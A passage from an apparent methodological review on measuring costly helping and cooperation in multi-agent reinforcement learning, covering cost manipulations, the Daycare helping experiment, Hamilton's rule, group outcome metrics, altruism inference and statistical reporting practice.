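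In Dictate apples, the agent also chooses how many apples to give up. With 12 apples in the room, an agent that presses at once gives up 12, while one that eats nine first gives up three. These two agents look equally generous if the experimenter counts only presses, so the experimenter should also record how many apples were left. That number can be compared with human behaviour, because Hughes and colleagues modelled the games on the dictator game from behavioural economics. In that game, one person decides how much of a sum to give to an anonymous stranger, and most people offer between 10% and 50%.

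Take apples shows that pressing a button is not in itself kind. But it is an imperfect control for the other two games, because only in this game does the poorer agent have the button. A better-controlled experiment would give the same agent each of the three buttons in turn.

### Time, distance, risk and energy

Apples are the simplest cost to count, but a designer can also charge the helper in other ways.

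Helping has a cost when it takes time the helper could spend collecting food. In Externality Mushrooms, as Agapiou and colleagues describe it, an agent digests a red mushroom instantly but needs 5 steps for a green one and 10 for a blue one. Willis and colleagues call the blue mushrooms altruistic because eating one rewards everyone except the eater. If an agent can normally eat 0.2 red mushrooms per step, 10 steps of digestion cost it a reward of 2, while the others gain 3 in total. Doubling the digestion time would raise the cost to 4 without changing the action needed to help, which is stepping onto a mushroom.

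The same delay can make an agent give up different amounts of food in different versions of an environment. In both SocialJax and the original version, a blue mushroom takes 10 steps longer than a red one. A red mushroom takes 10 steps in SocialJax, so an agent gives up at most about one red mushroom in the extra time. In the original version, it could have eaten several if they were close together.

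Distance adds a time cost to helping. If the helper has to walk to the recipient and back, it loses the food it could have collected in that time.

The cost of helping can be a risk of loss. *Collaborative Altruistic Safety in Coupled Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that accept additional danger to protect neighbours whose safety matters more to the system. If an act of help carries a 5% chance of losing 40 apples, its expected cost is 2 apples. Measuring such a cost takes many episodes. With one act of help per episode, there is a 36% chance that no loss occurs in 20 episodes, in which case the measured cost is zero.

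Energy is a natural measure of the cost of helping in worlds where agents have to stay fed. *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation* defines the "self-cost of help" as the helper's energy at the start of an episode minus its lowest energy during the episode. In the paper's corridor world, the helper has to fetch food from one end and carry it past a hazard to a partner at the other end. An agent that fetched the food and ate it itself would also lose some energy, so an experimenter would have to subtract that loss to isolate the cost of helping.

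### Raising the cost without making help harder to learn

Moving the recipient further away raises the cost of helping, but it also makes helping harder to learn. If an agent helps less after the recipient is moved ten cells away from its original position, either change may be the reason. An agent that explores at random is less likely to reach a distant recipient, so it has fewer chances to discover that help works. Any reward for helping also arrives later and is discounted more. The recipient may even be out of view, so the helper no longer notices when it needs something.

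A better approach is to keep the helper's route and actions the same and change how much it loses by helping. The designer can increase the reward for the food that the helper gives up, deduct a fixed amount from its reward each time it helps, or make it wait for some steps afterwards.

A large reward deduction for helping can discourage an agent from trying it often enough to learn its benefits, much as the full penalty in ColorGrid led agents to avoid all blocks. The designer can reduce this problem by letting the agent learn to help while the deduction is small, then increasing it gradually.

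Reducing the reward an agent loses by helping can also interfere with learning. If a designer removes this loss by making the helper's own food worthless, the helper may have no reason to learn to collect food.

Training a second helper only on the recipient's reward is a useful way to check whether helping can be learned at each cost level. If this second helper helps at every level but the helper under test stops at high cost, the cost is the likely reason.

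Another option is to train the helper at many different costs, then switch learning off and test it at new ones. If the helper can observe or infer the cost, this measures how it responds to costs it was not trained on.

### Mao and colleagues' test of a costly helper

Mao, Reinecke and colleagues (2023) used this last approach in *Doing the right thing for the right reason* to test whether an agent keeps helping as the cost rises. They took the idea from studies in which toddlers set aside an attractive toy to fetch an object for an adult. Their environment is based on Daycare, a game in the Melting Pot suite. It contains a tall agent, a short agent, and trees and shrubs that carry red or yellow fruit.

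| | Tall agent (the helper) | Short agent (the recipient) |
|---|---|---|
| Can pick fruit from | Trees and shrubs | Shrubs only, with a 30% chance of success per attempt |
| Gets a reward for eating | Any fruit | Yellow fruit only |
| Can tell apart | Trees and shrubs, but not the colours of fruit | The colours of fruit, but not trees and shrubs |

The tall agent can feed itself without help. The short agent needs the tall agent to bring down the yellow fruit in the trees, but the tall agent cannot see which fruit is yellow and has to learn this from what the short agent tries to pick.

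Mao and colleagues count a helping event only when three things happen in order:

1. The short agent tries to grasp a yellow fruit and fails.
2. The tall agent picks up that fruit and drops it.
3. The short agent picks it up and eats it.

This definition counts help only when it follows a visible need and succeeds. It leaves out fruit that the tall agent offers before the short agent has tried to get it. It can also count accidents as help, since a tall agent that often picks up and drops fruit will sometimes complete the sequence by chance.

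To vary the cost of helping, the researchers changed the size of an empty strip between the red fruit at the bottom of the map and the yellow fruit at the top. The tall agent cannot eat while it crosses this strip. At size 0, there is no strip and the two kinds of fruit are mixed together. The agents trained at size 0 and at every odd size from 1 to 15. The researchers then tested them at every even size from 0 to 20. Sizes 2 to 14 fell between training sizes, and sizes 16, 18 and 20 were larger than any used in training.

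The agents' networks no longer changed during the tests, but their memory let each agent adjust its behaviour to what it had seen so far in the episode. Because training had covered many distances, the researchers interpret changes in helping as responses to the new cost.

The three tall agents were trained identically except for the weight of a guilt-like deduction from their reward for having recently earned more than the short agent. The short agents were rewarded only for their own fruit.

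| Tall agent | Weight of the deduction | Helping as the strip widened |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | Consistently more than B |
| B | 0.5 | Less than A |
| C | 0.25 | None once the cost rose |

The stronger the deduction, the less helping declined as the strip widened. The researchers had expected this from agents with more concern for others.

### Break points and the two criteria

The test borrows from experiments on motivation in animals. In a progressive ratio experiment, an animal must make more responses for each successive reward, for example 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. The break point is where it stops responding, and researchers use this as a measure of the animal's motivation.

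In a related method, an animal chooses between a small reward that is easy to reach and a large one behind a barrier. Each time it chooses the large reward, the experimenters raise the barrier or reduce that reward, until the animal switches to the small one. The switching point shows how much effort the extra reward is worth to the animal.

A helper's break point would be the highest cost at which it still helps. To report one, a researcher has to decide in advance what counts as stopping, such as helping less than half as often as at zero cost. Mao and colleagues instead compare whole curves of helping against strip size. This avoids choosing a threshold but makes their helpers harder to compare with those in other environments.

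Their argument for linking cost to motive starts with a charity volunteer. A volunteer who only wants to impress a date will stop when the date leaves, while one who cares about the work will continue, at least until the shifts become too long. But a volunteer may also continue because they are insensitive to costs in general. Animal researchers treat an action that persists after its reward has lost its value as a sign of habit, so persistence alone could indicate either concern or rigidity.

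Mao and colleagues therefore set two criteria for saying that one agent behaves more morally than another:

- It is less sensitive to cost when the act is morally relevant, such as helping.
- It adjusts sensibly to cost when the act is morally neutral.

They tested only the first and say their results so far allow no conclusion about the agents' moral cognition. They also suspect that these agents would behave the same if the short agent were removed, which would make everything the agents do morally neutral.

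An experimenter could add the missing test fairly easily by giving the tall agent a fixed amount of fruit for carrying an object across the same strip to an empty square. A flexible agent would stop running this errand once the fruit it lost on the way exceeded the reward. If agent A stopped the errand at that point but continued to help at the same distance, it would meet both criteria. If it continued with both, its persistence would be little evidence that it was responding to the short agent.

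Even if an agent met both criteria, its motive would remain unclear. *When it's not easy to do the right thing* (2023), a study of how people judge costly moral acts, found that neither adults nor children inferred a moral desire when someone acted morally at a personal cost. They seemed to think that an obligation can directly move a person to act. This finding concerns people's judgments rather than what drives behaviour, but it shows that the inference from cost to motive is less obvious than the volunteer example suggests.

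### What the width of the strip measures

Strip size is an imperfect measure of cost because the tall agent can choose where to stay. If it normally eats 0.2 fruit per step, it gives up 4 fruits during the 20 steps it takes to cross a strip of 10 and come back. But the tall agent can also eat yellow fruit, so if it stays in the yellow patch after crossing, it gives up only what it would have eaten while handling fruit for the short agent.

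In meltingpot-pz, a software package that includes a public version of Daycare, an agent uses the same action to grasp and to drop. Handing over a fruit therefore takes at least two steps, in which the agent could have eaten 0.4 fruit at this rate. The table compares the cost of ten helping events for a tall agent that starts in the red patch, assuming both patches have plenty of fruit.

| Strip size | Goes back to the red patch after each event | Stays in the yellow patch |
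|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 fruits | 4 fruits |
| 10 | 44 fruits | 6 fruits |
| 20 | 84 fruits | 8 fruits |

An agent that stays in the yellow patch avoids most of the cost of helping, so it can seem insensitive to cost. Agent A may have helped more than agent B because it was willing to bear a higher cost, or because it spent more time in the yellow patch. To distinguish these explanations, an experimenter could count the fruit each tall agent eats and plot helping against the measured cost. The experimenter could also make yellow fruit worthless to the tall agent, which would then have to return to the red patch to eat.

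The size of the strip also affects what the tall agent can see. Its view extends nine cells ahead, so if strip size is measured in cells, a tall agent at the edge of the red patch can no longer see the yellow patch, or the short agent's failed attempts there, once the strip reaches nine. Less help at larger sizes could therefore reflect missing information as well as higher cost. Giving the tall agent a signal whenever the short agent fails, regardless of where the tall agent is, would remove this difference.

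The guilt-like deduction raises a further difficulty because it depends on a running total of recent rewards, 97.5% of which carries over to the next step. A fruit eaten while the tall agent is ahead therefore keeps adding to the deduction long afterwards. If the agent stays ahead and later rewards count in full, the deductions add up to 40 times the weight, or 30 times the fruit's reward for agent A and 10 times for agent C. These agents can lose more than they gain by eating, so walking through a strip without fruit may not reduce the total they learned to maximise. If so, agent A's persistence shows more about how strongly the designers had reduced the value of its own food than about its willingness to bear a loss.

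The comparison also uses only one trained agent per weight, and three agents would fall into the expected order by chance one time in six. Training several agents per weight, including some with a weight of 0, would make the result much stronger. *Doing the right thing for the right reason* was a workshop paper, and Mao and colleagues call for a more sensitive evaluation. The paper is mainly useful for its method, which other researchers can improve.

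A small change in which agent is rewarded can remove the sacrifice from helping. In Softmax's *Daycare*, an online version in which people enter AI policies as players, the parent scores only when the child eats. The parent still has to work out which fruit the child wants, but it gives up nothing by providing it. This version therefore tests only how well an agent infers another's goal.

### Varying benefit and cost together

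How much an agent should be willing to sacrifice also depends on how much its help achieves. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues found that the largest sacrifices in Craft-World saved the next agent no more than the helper gave up.

Most studies that vary benefit and cost use the donation game, where each player chooses whether to give another player a benefit b at a cost c to itself. If b = 5 and c = 1, giving lowers the giver's payoff by 1 and raises the recipient's by 5. Researchers can change either number without changing the action or making it harder to perform.

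The button games fit the same scheme. In Give apples, helping has a benefit and almost no cost, while in Dictate apples the cost equals the benefit. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) points out that when c equals b, cooperation is a pure transfer from one player to the other. Two players who both cooperate then earn the same as two who both defect, so a selfish player has no reason to cooperate, even in repeated play with a perfect memory. Dictate apples is therefore a demanding test of generosity but a poor test of whether agents can learn to trade favours.

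*The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning* (2022) keeps the benefit at 5 and sets the cost to 1, 2 or 3. It calculates that the incentive to cooperate shrinks as the cost rises, for agents that divide their concern between themselves, their team and everyone. However, raising the cost from 1 to 3 both increases the giver's loss and reduces the benefit per unit given up, so an agent that cooperates less might be reacting to either.

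*Coopshift* (2026), a study of cooperation among language models, separates the cost of helping from the benefit to others. Each of three players starts with 2 points and can pay c points to give b points to each of the other two. The cost c is 0.2, 0.6 or 1.2, and at each cost the total benefit to the others is 1.1, 1.4, 2.0 or 2.4 times c. At c = 0.6, for instance, b ranges from 0.33 to 0.72, but giving always leaves the giver 0.6 points worse off than keeping its points. If an agent gives more often as b rises, it is responding to what others gain. In repeated play it may also expect more in return, so only a single anonymous round would rule out self-interest.

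The paper also includes a volunteer game, where a single volunteer provides a benefit for everyone. The cost of volunteering ranges from 12.5% to 87.5% of the benefit each player receives. Even at the highest cost, a player does better by volunteering than if nobody does. An agent that volunteers when the cost is high may therefore simply expect that the others won't.

### How the learner affects the threshold

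Chiva Gil (2026), in *Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that see each other's reputation before playing, and varied the ratio of the benefit of helping to its cost from 2 to 8. How often agents cooperated depended on the learning algorithm as well as the ratio. Because a good reputation brings later benefits in this game, a gift that costs the agent something now can increase its long-run return. Counting only the immediate payment would therefore overstate the cost of helping.

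The amount of training also affects how often agents cooperate. *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) reports results for a donation game with a benefit of 0.5 and a cost of 0.3, which it treats as a stricter dilemma than the same game with a cost of 0.1. After 30,000 steps on one type of network, agents cooperated 73% of the time in groups of 10, 40% in groups of 30 and 34% in groups of 60, with the same benefit and cost in each. The larger groups may have needed more training, so their lower rates are not evidence that their agents were less willing to help at this cost.

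### Hamilton's rule as a prediction

Hamilton's rule, from evolutionary biology, predicts that natural selection favours an altruistic act when rb > c, where c is the cost to the helper, b is the benefit to the recipient, and r is their genetic relatedness. If r is 0.5, help should spread only when the benefit is more than twice the cost.

Artificial agents do not reproduce in the ordinary sense, so researchers must decide what replaces genes and offspring. *Hamilton's Rule for Enabling Altruism in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) measures costs and benefits by how quickly agents complete their tasks and bases relatedness on their tasks and goals.

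Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, gave each learning agent a string of artificial genes. An agent's reward was its own payoff plus the other player's payoff multiplied by h, the share of genes they had in common. In one experiment, 64 agents with six genes each played the Prisoner's Dilemma against all the others and could recognise each opponent. The cost of cooperating was 1, and the researchers varied the benefit. Agents cooperated when h was greater than the cost divided by the benefit, as Hamilton's rule predicts. If the benefit is twice the cost, for example, an agent should cooperate with opponents that share at least four of its six genes. When the reward left out the other player's payoff, all the agents defected.

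The rule follows directly from the reward, so the match is not very surprising. Cooperating changes an agent's total by hb − c, which is positive exactly when h is greater than c/b. The experiment shows that simple learners can find the best choice when it depends on the opponent. With two agents, the condition is also the one behind the self-interest level, with h in place of (1 − s)/s.

In a second experiment, agents could not recognise their opponents but mostly met others with the same genes. They cooperated more when the benefit was larger and when fewer of their connections led outside their own community. Both experiments use payoff tables, but Rosseau and colleagues plan to move to a world with space, food and reproduction, where the cost of an act will be much harder to calculate.

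In *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011) had already tested the rule in a world with movement and food. Their agents were simulated robots controlled by small neural networks that changed through artificial evolution. Groups of eight robots pushed food items to a white wall. For each item it delivered, a robot either kept a reward of c or gave it up so that the other seven could share a benefit of b equally.

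A robot had to find and push the food in the same way whether it kept or shared the reward, and one output of its network determined whether it shared. The researchers could therefore change the cost (c) and benefit (b) of helping without changing the movements that helping required, which makes this design a particularly good way to control cost.

They combined five ratios of cost to benefit (c/b) with five levels of relatedness (r), from unrelated robots to identical clones. For each of the 25 combinations, they evolved 20 separate populations for 500 generations. Sharing became common whenever r was greater than c/b and stayed rare whenever it was smaller. The rewards were set up so that costs and benefits added together, which is often not true of real acts of help, so the result supports the rule under favourable conditions. The result also concerns evolution over generations, and an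 agent that learns from its own reward within its lifetime may not follow the rule.

When r equaled c/b, robots shared about half of the food on average, but populations differed much more from each other than at other settings. Neither sharing nor keeping food had an advantage there, so which one spread depended on chance. Researchers looking for a break point will probably see the same variation, so they would need more training runs near it than at very low or very high costs.

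Researchers also need to know how much help would occur by accident. *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* measured this after 500 generations by comparing how often robots helped a visible partner with how often they helped an invisible one, which they could do only by chance. Robots that had evolved with unrelated partners helped visible partners less often than invisible ones, so they were actively avoiding giving help. In Mao and colleagues' world, hiding the short agent from the tall one would give this kind of baseline for each strip size.

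## Measuring cooperation and helping

Most studies of these environments report the group's total return, but groups that behave very differently can earn the same total. Five agents in Cleanup could earn 300 between them by taking turns cleaning the river and eating 60 apples each, or by having two agents clean for the whole episode while the other three eat 100 apples each. In Harvest, a group could earn the same total while three agents keep the other two away from the apples. Perolat and colleagues argue that no single number can describe a group whose members' interests partly conflict, so they track four measures.

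### Four measures of the group's outcome

In these formulas, N is the number of agents, T is the number of steps in an episode, and Rᵢ is the return of agent i. Researchers average the results over many episodes.

- Collective return, or efficiency: U = (R₁ + … + R_N) / T
- Equality: E = 1 − (Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|) / (2N Σᵢ Rᵢ)
- Sustainability: S = (t₁ + … + t_N) / N, where tᵢ is the average time step at which agent i receives a reward
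- Peace: P = (NT − the total number of steps agents spend in time-out) / T

Perolat and colleagues describe U as an average over agents, but their formula divides the total by the number of steps. Hughes and colleagues repeat both versions. For five agents that earn a combined reward of 300 in 1,000 steps, the formula gives 0.3 and the description gives 60, so readers need to check which one a study used.

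Fines can also make the collective return lower than the harvest. A group that eats 400 apples and gives four fines has a collective return of 196, because each fine subtracts 51. Hughes and colleagues therefore also plot the number of apples eaten.

Equality is one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. To calculate the coefficient, add up the absolute differences in earnings between all pairs of agents, counting each pair twice, and divide by twice the number of agents times their total earnings. When five agents earn 60 each, there are no differences, so equality is 1. When they earn 0, 0, 100, 100 and 100, six pairs differ by 100, so the sum is 1,200. Dividing by 2 × 5 × 300 = 3,000 gives a Gini coefficient of 0.4, so equality is 0.6.

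This score of 0.6 could come from either a group with two generous cleaners or a group that shut two agents out. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to check what the two agents with no apples were doing.

Equality scores from groups of different sizes are not directly comparable, because the score when one agent takes everything is 1/N, which is 0.2 for five agents but 0.08 for twelve. Equality is undefined if nobody earns anything, as in SocialJax's Cleanup with individual rewards. Fines can also push equality far outside its normal range. For example, if four agents earn 40 each and a fifth ends at −150, equality is −14.2.

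Sustainability measures whether rewards continue through the episode. Agents that eat steadily for 1,000 steps score about 500, while agents that strip the field in the first 200 steps score about 100. In Perolat and colleagues' experiment, sustainability was already falling during the first 900 episodes of training, while the harvest was still high, so signs of the coming collapse appeared in sustainability before they appeared in the return.

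But a slow start also raises the score. In Cleanup, agents score 800 if they need 600 steps to clear the river and then eat until the end of the episode. A more efficient group that starts eating at step 100 scores only 550.

Peace is the average number of agents not in time-out. With twelve agents, it is 12 if no agent hits another, and each 25-step time-out lowers it by 0.025 in a 1,000-step episode. In an environment with fines but no time-outs, peace always equals the number of agents, however often they fine each other. Hughes and colleagues use fines, and in their paper P stands for the number of waste cells cleaned, not peace.

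All four measures describe the group as a whole and can hide a division within it. In one experiment, Perolat and colleagues let only one of twelve agents use the time-out beam. That agent stayed in a smaller part of the map than the others, collected more apples and kept its territory productive, while the other eleven generally depleted the rest of the map. The researchers saw this by plotting each agent's return against how widely it moved.

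### Counting what agents do

Researchers can also count particular actions. Each count in the table is useful, but each leaves something out.

| Measure | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Beam use | Shots fired | Whether the shots hit, and whether they protected the apples or only helped the shooter |
| Wolves per capture | Wolves near the prey when one catches it | The number of captures, and wolves that were close by chance |
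| Waste cleaned | Pieces of waste removed | How dirty the river stayed, and who did the work |
| Coins of one's own colour | Coins taken without harming the partner | Coins taken at the partner's expense |
| Gifts | Tokens passed to others | How many tokens the giver had, and what it got back |
| Help events per opportunity | Share of needs that the helper met | Needs that the helper prevented or never came near |
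| Rescue rate | Share of trapped recipients that got free | Recipients that would have escaped alone |
| Delay before help | Steps between need and help | Needs that nobody met |

The amount of waste cleaned does not measure how clean a group keeps the river. In the original Cleanup, any group that holds pollution steady below saturation removes about 500 pieces of waste in 1,000 steps, whether the river is almost clean or almost saturated. Apples grow much faster when it is almost clean. Experimenters should therefore record the pollution level along with the number of pieces each agent removes.

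Gift counts depend on whether the researcher counts tokens given or tokens received. In Gift Refinement, Guo and colleagues count the tokens that agents receive. Tokens triple with each gift, so if one agent gives away one token and the recipient passes on all three it got, the count is 12, although agents gave away only four tokens.

Wolves per capture is an average, so it does not show how many captures the wolves made together. A pair that averages 1.9 wolves over ten captures made nine of them together. A pair that averages 1.3 over 40 captures made 12 together, but would look much less cooperative.

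### Why a rate needs a denominator

When measuring how often an agent fired in Gathering, Leibo and colleagues counted only the time when both agents were in play. Otherwise, an agent that is good at removing its rival would seem more peaceful than it is, because it would have fewer chances to fire at it. Suppose an agent fires 50 times in 1,000 steps, but its rival is in time-out for half of them. If the agent fires only when its rival is in play, it fires once every 20 steps overall, but once every ten steps when there is someone to hit.

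Results in Coins can depend heavily on the denominator. Guo and colleagues' agents collected 101 coins of their own colour with individual rewards and 164 with a common reward. Each coin of the wrong colour lowers the combined return by 1, and the selfish agents' return was only 39, so they must also have taken about 62 of those. Counting only coins of their own colour leaves these out and makes the selfish agents look more than half as cooperative as the agents with a common reward.

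The selfish agents and the others picked up about the same total number of coins, but the right colour made up 62% of the selfish agents' coins and almost 100% of the others'. Agents that ignored colour would reach 50%, so the selfish agents did only slightly better than that.

Comparing counts with returns can also expose errors. Guo and colleagues write that VDN, which learns a shared team value as the sum of the agents' individual values, outperformed individual rewards in Coins, but they also report that its agents collected only 15 coins of their own colour. Only those coins raise the combined return, so it could not have exceeded 15, well below 39. Either one of the figures is wrong or the researchers measured them over different periods.

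The rate of helping is the number of times an agent helps divided by the number of opportunities it has to help. An opportunity exists when the recipient has a need that the helper can observe and meet. An agent that helps 12 times in 60 opportunities has a rate of 20%, and one that helps 6 times in 8 has a rate of 75%, although it helped half as many times. In Mao and colleagues' fruit-picking task, each failed attempt by the short agent to grasp a yellow fruit could count as an opportunity.

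The helper partly controls the number of opportunities to help, which is the denominator of the helping rate. It can avoid opportunities by staying where it never sees the recipient, or prevent needs from arising by leaving food nearby in advance. A study should therefore report the number of opportunities next to the rate. It should also leave episodes with no opportunities out of the average rather than count them as zero.

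A rescue rate needs a baseline without a helper. If a trapped recipient escapes in 30% of episodes alone and in 65% with a helper present, the helper raises the escape rate by 35 percentage points, which is half of the cases that would otherwise have failed.

The average delay before help is misleading if it covers only the cases in which help came. Suppose one helper responds in 10 of 100 cases, after five steps each time, and another responds in 90, after 20 steps. The first has the shorter average delay but leaves 90 recipients without help. Plotting the share of recipients still waiting after each number of steps avoids this problem. An experimenter can also subtract the time the helper needed to reach the recipient from the delay to find how long it spent on other things.

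### When leaving more apples is not better

In Harvest, Guo and colleagues measure cooperation by the number of apples left on the map, since agents that overharvest leave almost none. The table shows the results for the open map. When an agent earns a lot compared with the others, the "full altruism" setting reduces the reward it learns from.

| Training | Apples left | Mean return |
|---|---|---|
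| Individual rewards | 0.91 | 67 |
| Common reward | 23.68 | 420 |
| Partial exchange of rewards, at the best ratio | 28.57 | 393 |
| Full altruism | 37.67 | 255 |

The fully altruistic agents are the most cooperative when measured by the number of apples left. But they earn 39% less than agents with a common reward. Guo and colleagues suggest that these agents leave apples for the others, and when every agent does this, nobody eats them. They note that in an extreme case, agents might collect no apples and the measure would stay high.

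The extra apples do little good because regrowth is already fastest with three apples nearby, and every apple left on the map occupies a site where a new one could grow.

The problem was smaller on the other two maps. With two entrances to each room, fully altruistic agents left 25 apples instead of 18 and earned 234 instead of 342. With one entrance, they left 23 instead of 18 and earned 310 instead of 338, a gap slightly smaller than the standard deviation of the common-reward result.

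The number of apples remaining is still a good way to detect overharvesting, but to detect cooperation, an experimenter also needs the number eaten. It is better to average the number remaining over the whole episode than to count at the end, because taking the last apples in the final steps harms nobody.

### Inferring concern for others from behaviour

Researchers can try to estimate how much weight an agent gives to others' rewards instead of counting acts. The most reward an agent will give up to help provides a rough estimate. For example, an agent that will give up at most 2 to bring its partner 5 seems to value the partner's reward at 0.4 of its own. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, estimate the weight from complete records of play. They use a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the rewards that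 would explain an agent's behaviour.

They assume that agent i, in a group of n, tries to maximise

Rᵢ = rᵢ + λᵢ / (n − 1) × (the sum of the other agents' r).

Here r is each agent's own reward, which Villin and Dimitrakakis call the intrinsic reward, although most of this literature uses that term for a reward the designer adds. The altruism level λ is 0 for a selfish agent and negative for one that gains when others lose. At λ = 1, an agent gives the others' average reward as much weight as its own. When every agent's λ is n − 1, they all share the same reward. Exchanging rewards at a ratio of 0.5 in a group of seven corresponds to λ = 3.

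The main difficulty is that different combinations of r and λ can explain the same behaviour. A chef who keeps handing onions to the cook may want the cook to do well, or may like handing over onions. Observing the chef with another partner who has no use for onions would help distinguish these explanations, because a chef who cares about others would then do something else.

Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that, in general, each agent's behaviour determines λ exactly if the agent plays in two groups whose members behave differently enough. In a two-player game, three agents who play in all three possible pairs can be enough to meet this condition. The proof assumes that researchers know the agents' policies exactly, and that each agent responds to its partners as well as it can, apart from a known amount of randomness.

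Real records are limited, so their best-performing method estimates λ in two steps:

1. It finds a range of policies that could have produced the recorded actions.
2. It tries many combinations of r and λ and gives more weight to those under which the policies are close to each agent's best response to its partners, allowing for some randomness.

The first test of the method used randomly generated three-player games with 512 states, four agents and 200 recorded episodes of 1,000 steps each. The error was scaled so that random guessing scores 1. The error in λ was 0.024 with records from several groups, and 0.352 with the same number of episodes from only one group. If random guessing means picking any λ between −5 and 5, the typical error was about 0.6 with several groups and 2.4 with one. An error of 0.6 is small enough to separate strongly altruistic agents from selfish ones, but an error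 of 2.4 often is not.

The second test used a small kitchen based on *Overcooked*, with three chefs working in pairs. The error was 0.008 with several groups and 0.076 with one. These figures overstate the method's accuracy because all the chefs had true levels between −0.25 and 0. If random guessing again covers the whole scale, a method that rated every chef as purely selfish would have an error of only about 0.0025.

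The method's use in the kitchen provides better evidence. Villin and Dimitrakakis used the inferred rewards to build an artificial partner with a chosen level of altruism, from −8 to 8. Its effect on the other chef's return closely matched that of a partner built from the true rewards, although the method had learned only from slightly antisocial chefs. With an earlier method, raising the partner's intended altruism did not help the other chef and sometimes harmed it.

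The tests favoured the method in one respect, because the recorded agents behaved exactly as the theory assumes. The method also assumes that agents know what their partners want and treat all partners alike, and it needs a complete model of the game's rules. The kitchen had only 3,420 states, far fewer than Cleanup or Harvest. For now, the method suits small, purpose-built tasks where the experimenter can rotate the partners.

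### Reporting the results

Groups of agents trained in the same way may behave differently, because training runs differ in their random starting values, known as seeds, and in the random actions that agents try. If five agents train together and then play 100 test episodes, the results show how that group behaves but provide only one independent observation of the training method.

*TANDEM* (2026) compares multi-agent learning methods by training one policy per method and testing each in 100 new worlds. The researchers state that their statistical test compares only these particular policies, not the methods in general, because they used their computing budget for more worlds instead of more training runs. They gave every method the same worlds, with separate sets for training, checking progress and the final test. This is good practice in any study, but it doesn't replace repeated training.

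The number of training runs a study needs depends on its question. *Position* (2024), a paper on the limits of benchmarking, finds that reliably identifying the best algorithm can take hundreds or thousands of seeds for each algorithm in each environment. It recommends experiments that explain how an algorithm behaves instead of experiments that rank algorithms.

A few runs can be enough to show that a change in the reward makes agents help more, if the effect is large. If the change had no effect, there would be a 1 in 20 chance that all three runs with it showed more helping than all three without it. With five runs of each, the chance would be 1 in 252.

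Smaller differences are risky to interpret. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes an analysis of Atari games in which comparing averages from five runs per game made a worthless change look beneficial more than half the time. The analysis recommended the interquartile mean, which averages only the middle half of the results. For a set of single-agent tasks, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) recommends reporting the median of at least five runs, along with either each run's result or a measure of spread.

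Mean and median returns can hide the main result of a cooperation experiment, because some groups may learn to cooperate while others collapse. If five runs have returns of 0, 0, 0, 900 and 950, the median is 0 and the mean is 370, and neither shows that the groups in two of the five runs solved the problem. Plotting every run and stating how many groups cooperated is more informative.

The Cleanup results in SocialJax show why the number of runs matters. The mean return was 470 higher at an exchange ratio of 0.5 than at 0.75, but the standard deviations were 340 and 410. If each figure came from five runs, the difference would be about twice its standard error, which is suggestive but not conclusive. With three runs, the evidence would be weaker. Guo and colleagues do not state how many runs they used, and the settings they list for Cleanup specify one seed.

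Papers on cooperative MARL often leave out details of their evaluations. *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (2022) examined papers on teams with a shared reward. Of its 75 main papers, 71% reported the number of independent training runs, and only 35% reported the number of test episodes at each evaluation. Singh, Mahjoub and colleagues (2023), in *How much can change in a year?*, added newer papers and found that many still left out measures of uncertainty and other evaluation details.

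*Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026), a set of mixed-motive environments, uses seven seeds, which shows how much the results vary, and repeats one of them on a second machine to test whether the software produces identical results.

Tuning can also determine which method scores higher. Researchers usually try several values for settings such as the learning rate, and a new method will look better if they try more values for it than for the baseline. *Dispelling the Mirage of Progress in Offline MARL* (2024) reviewed papers on agents that learn from recorded data and found that none controlled for how much the researchers tuned their methods by running agents in the environment.

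Guo and colleagues chose the strength of their altruism term under full altruism and kept it for all the weaker settings, which may have favoured full altruism.

For a fair comparison, every method, including the selfish baseline, should get the same number of trials. In a social dilemma, the researcher should also tune selfish agents for their own returns. Tuning them for the group's return would favour settings that make them worse at pursuing their own returns, so the baseline would look more cooperative than it should.

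## Finding out why an agent helps

Two agents that help equally often can have different reasons for helping. Suppose an agent in Cleanup regularly clears waste from the river. There are at least four possible causes:

- Added reward: the designer has made the agent's reward depend on how the others fare.
- Later payment: cleaning makes apples grow that the agent eats later, or the other agents reward it for cleaning.
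- Habit: cleaning paid off earlier in training, and the agent continues even when it achieves nothing.
- Accident: the agent clears waste as a side effect of something else, such as trying actions at random.

### Conditions that separate the causes

An experimenter can test one cause against another by changing a single condition and checking whether the agent still helps.

| Possible causes | Condition to change | Result |
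|---|---|---|
| Added reward or later payment | Train an identical agent without the added reward | If it still learns to help, helping pays |
| Added reward or habit | Test with a recipient that visibly needs nothing | Help from habit continues |
| Added reward or accident | Hide the recipient | Accidental help continues |
| Later payment or habit | End the payment, and let the agent observe that it has ended | Help from habit continues |
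| Later payment or accident | Train an identical agent in a world where helping never pays | Accidental help still appears |
| Habit or accident | Remove the cue that normally comes before help, such as the recipient's failed attempt | Accidental help continues |

These tests work only if the agent has experience with both hungry and full partners. An agent that has only met hungry partners may feed a full one because it never had a chance to learn the difference.

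Removing an added reward after training ends doesn't change how a trained network behaves, because the network chooses actions from observations without calculating its reward. To test whether the reward caused the helping, the experimenter has to train new agents without it, or continue training and see whether the helping fades. An agent that plans by predicting its own reward, however, will respond to the removal at once.

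In an ablation, researchers remove one part of an agent. A careful ablation study includes a sham version, which follows the same procedure but leaves the part intact. If helping also stops in the sham version, the procedure itself is the cause.

### Guilt and envy

The guilt-like term that Hughes and colleagues added to their agents' reward comes from a model of fairness by the economists Fehr and Schmidt. The full version also contains a term for envy. At each step, agent i learns from

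uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σⱼ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σⱼ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0).

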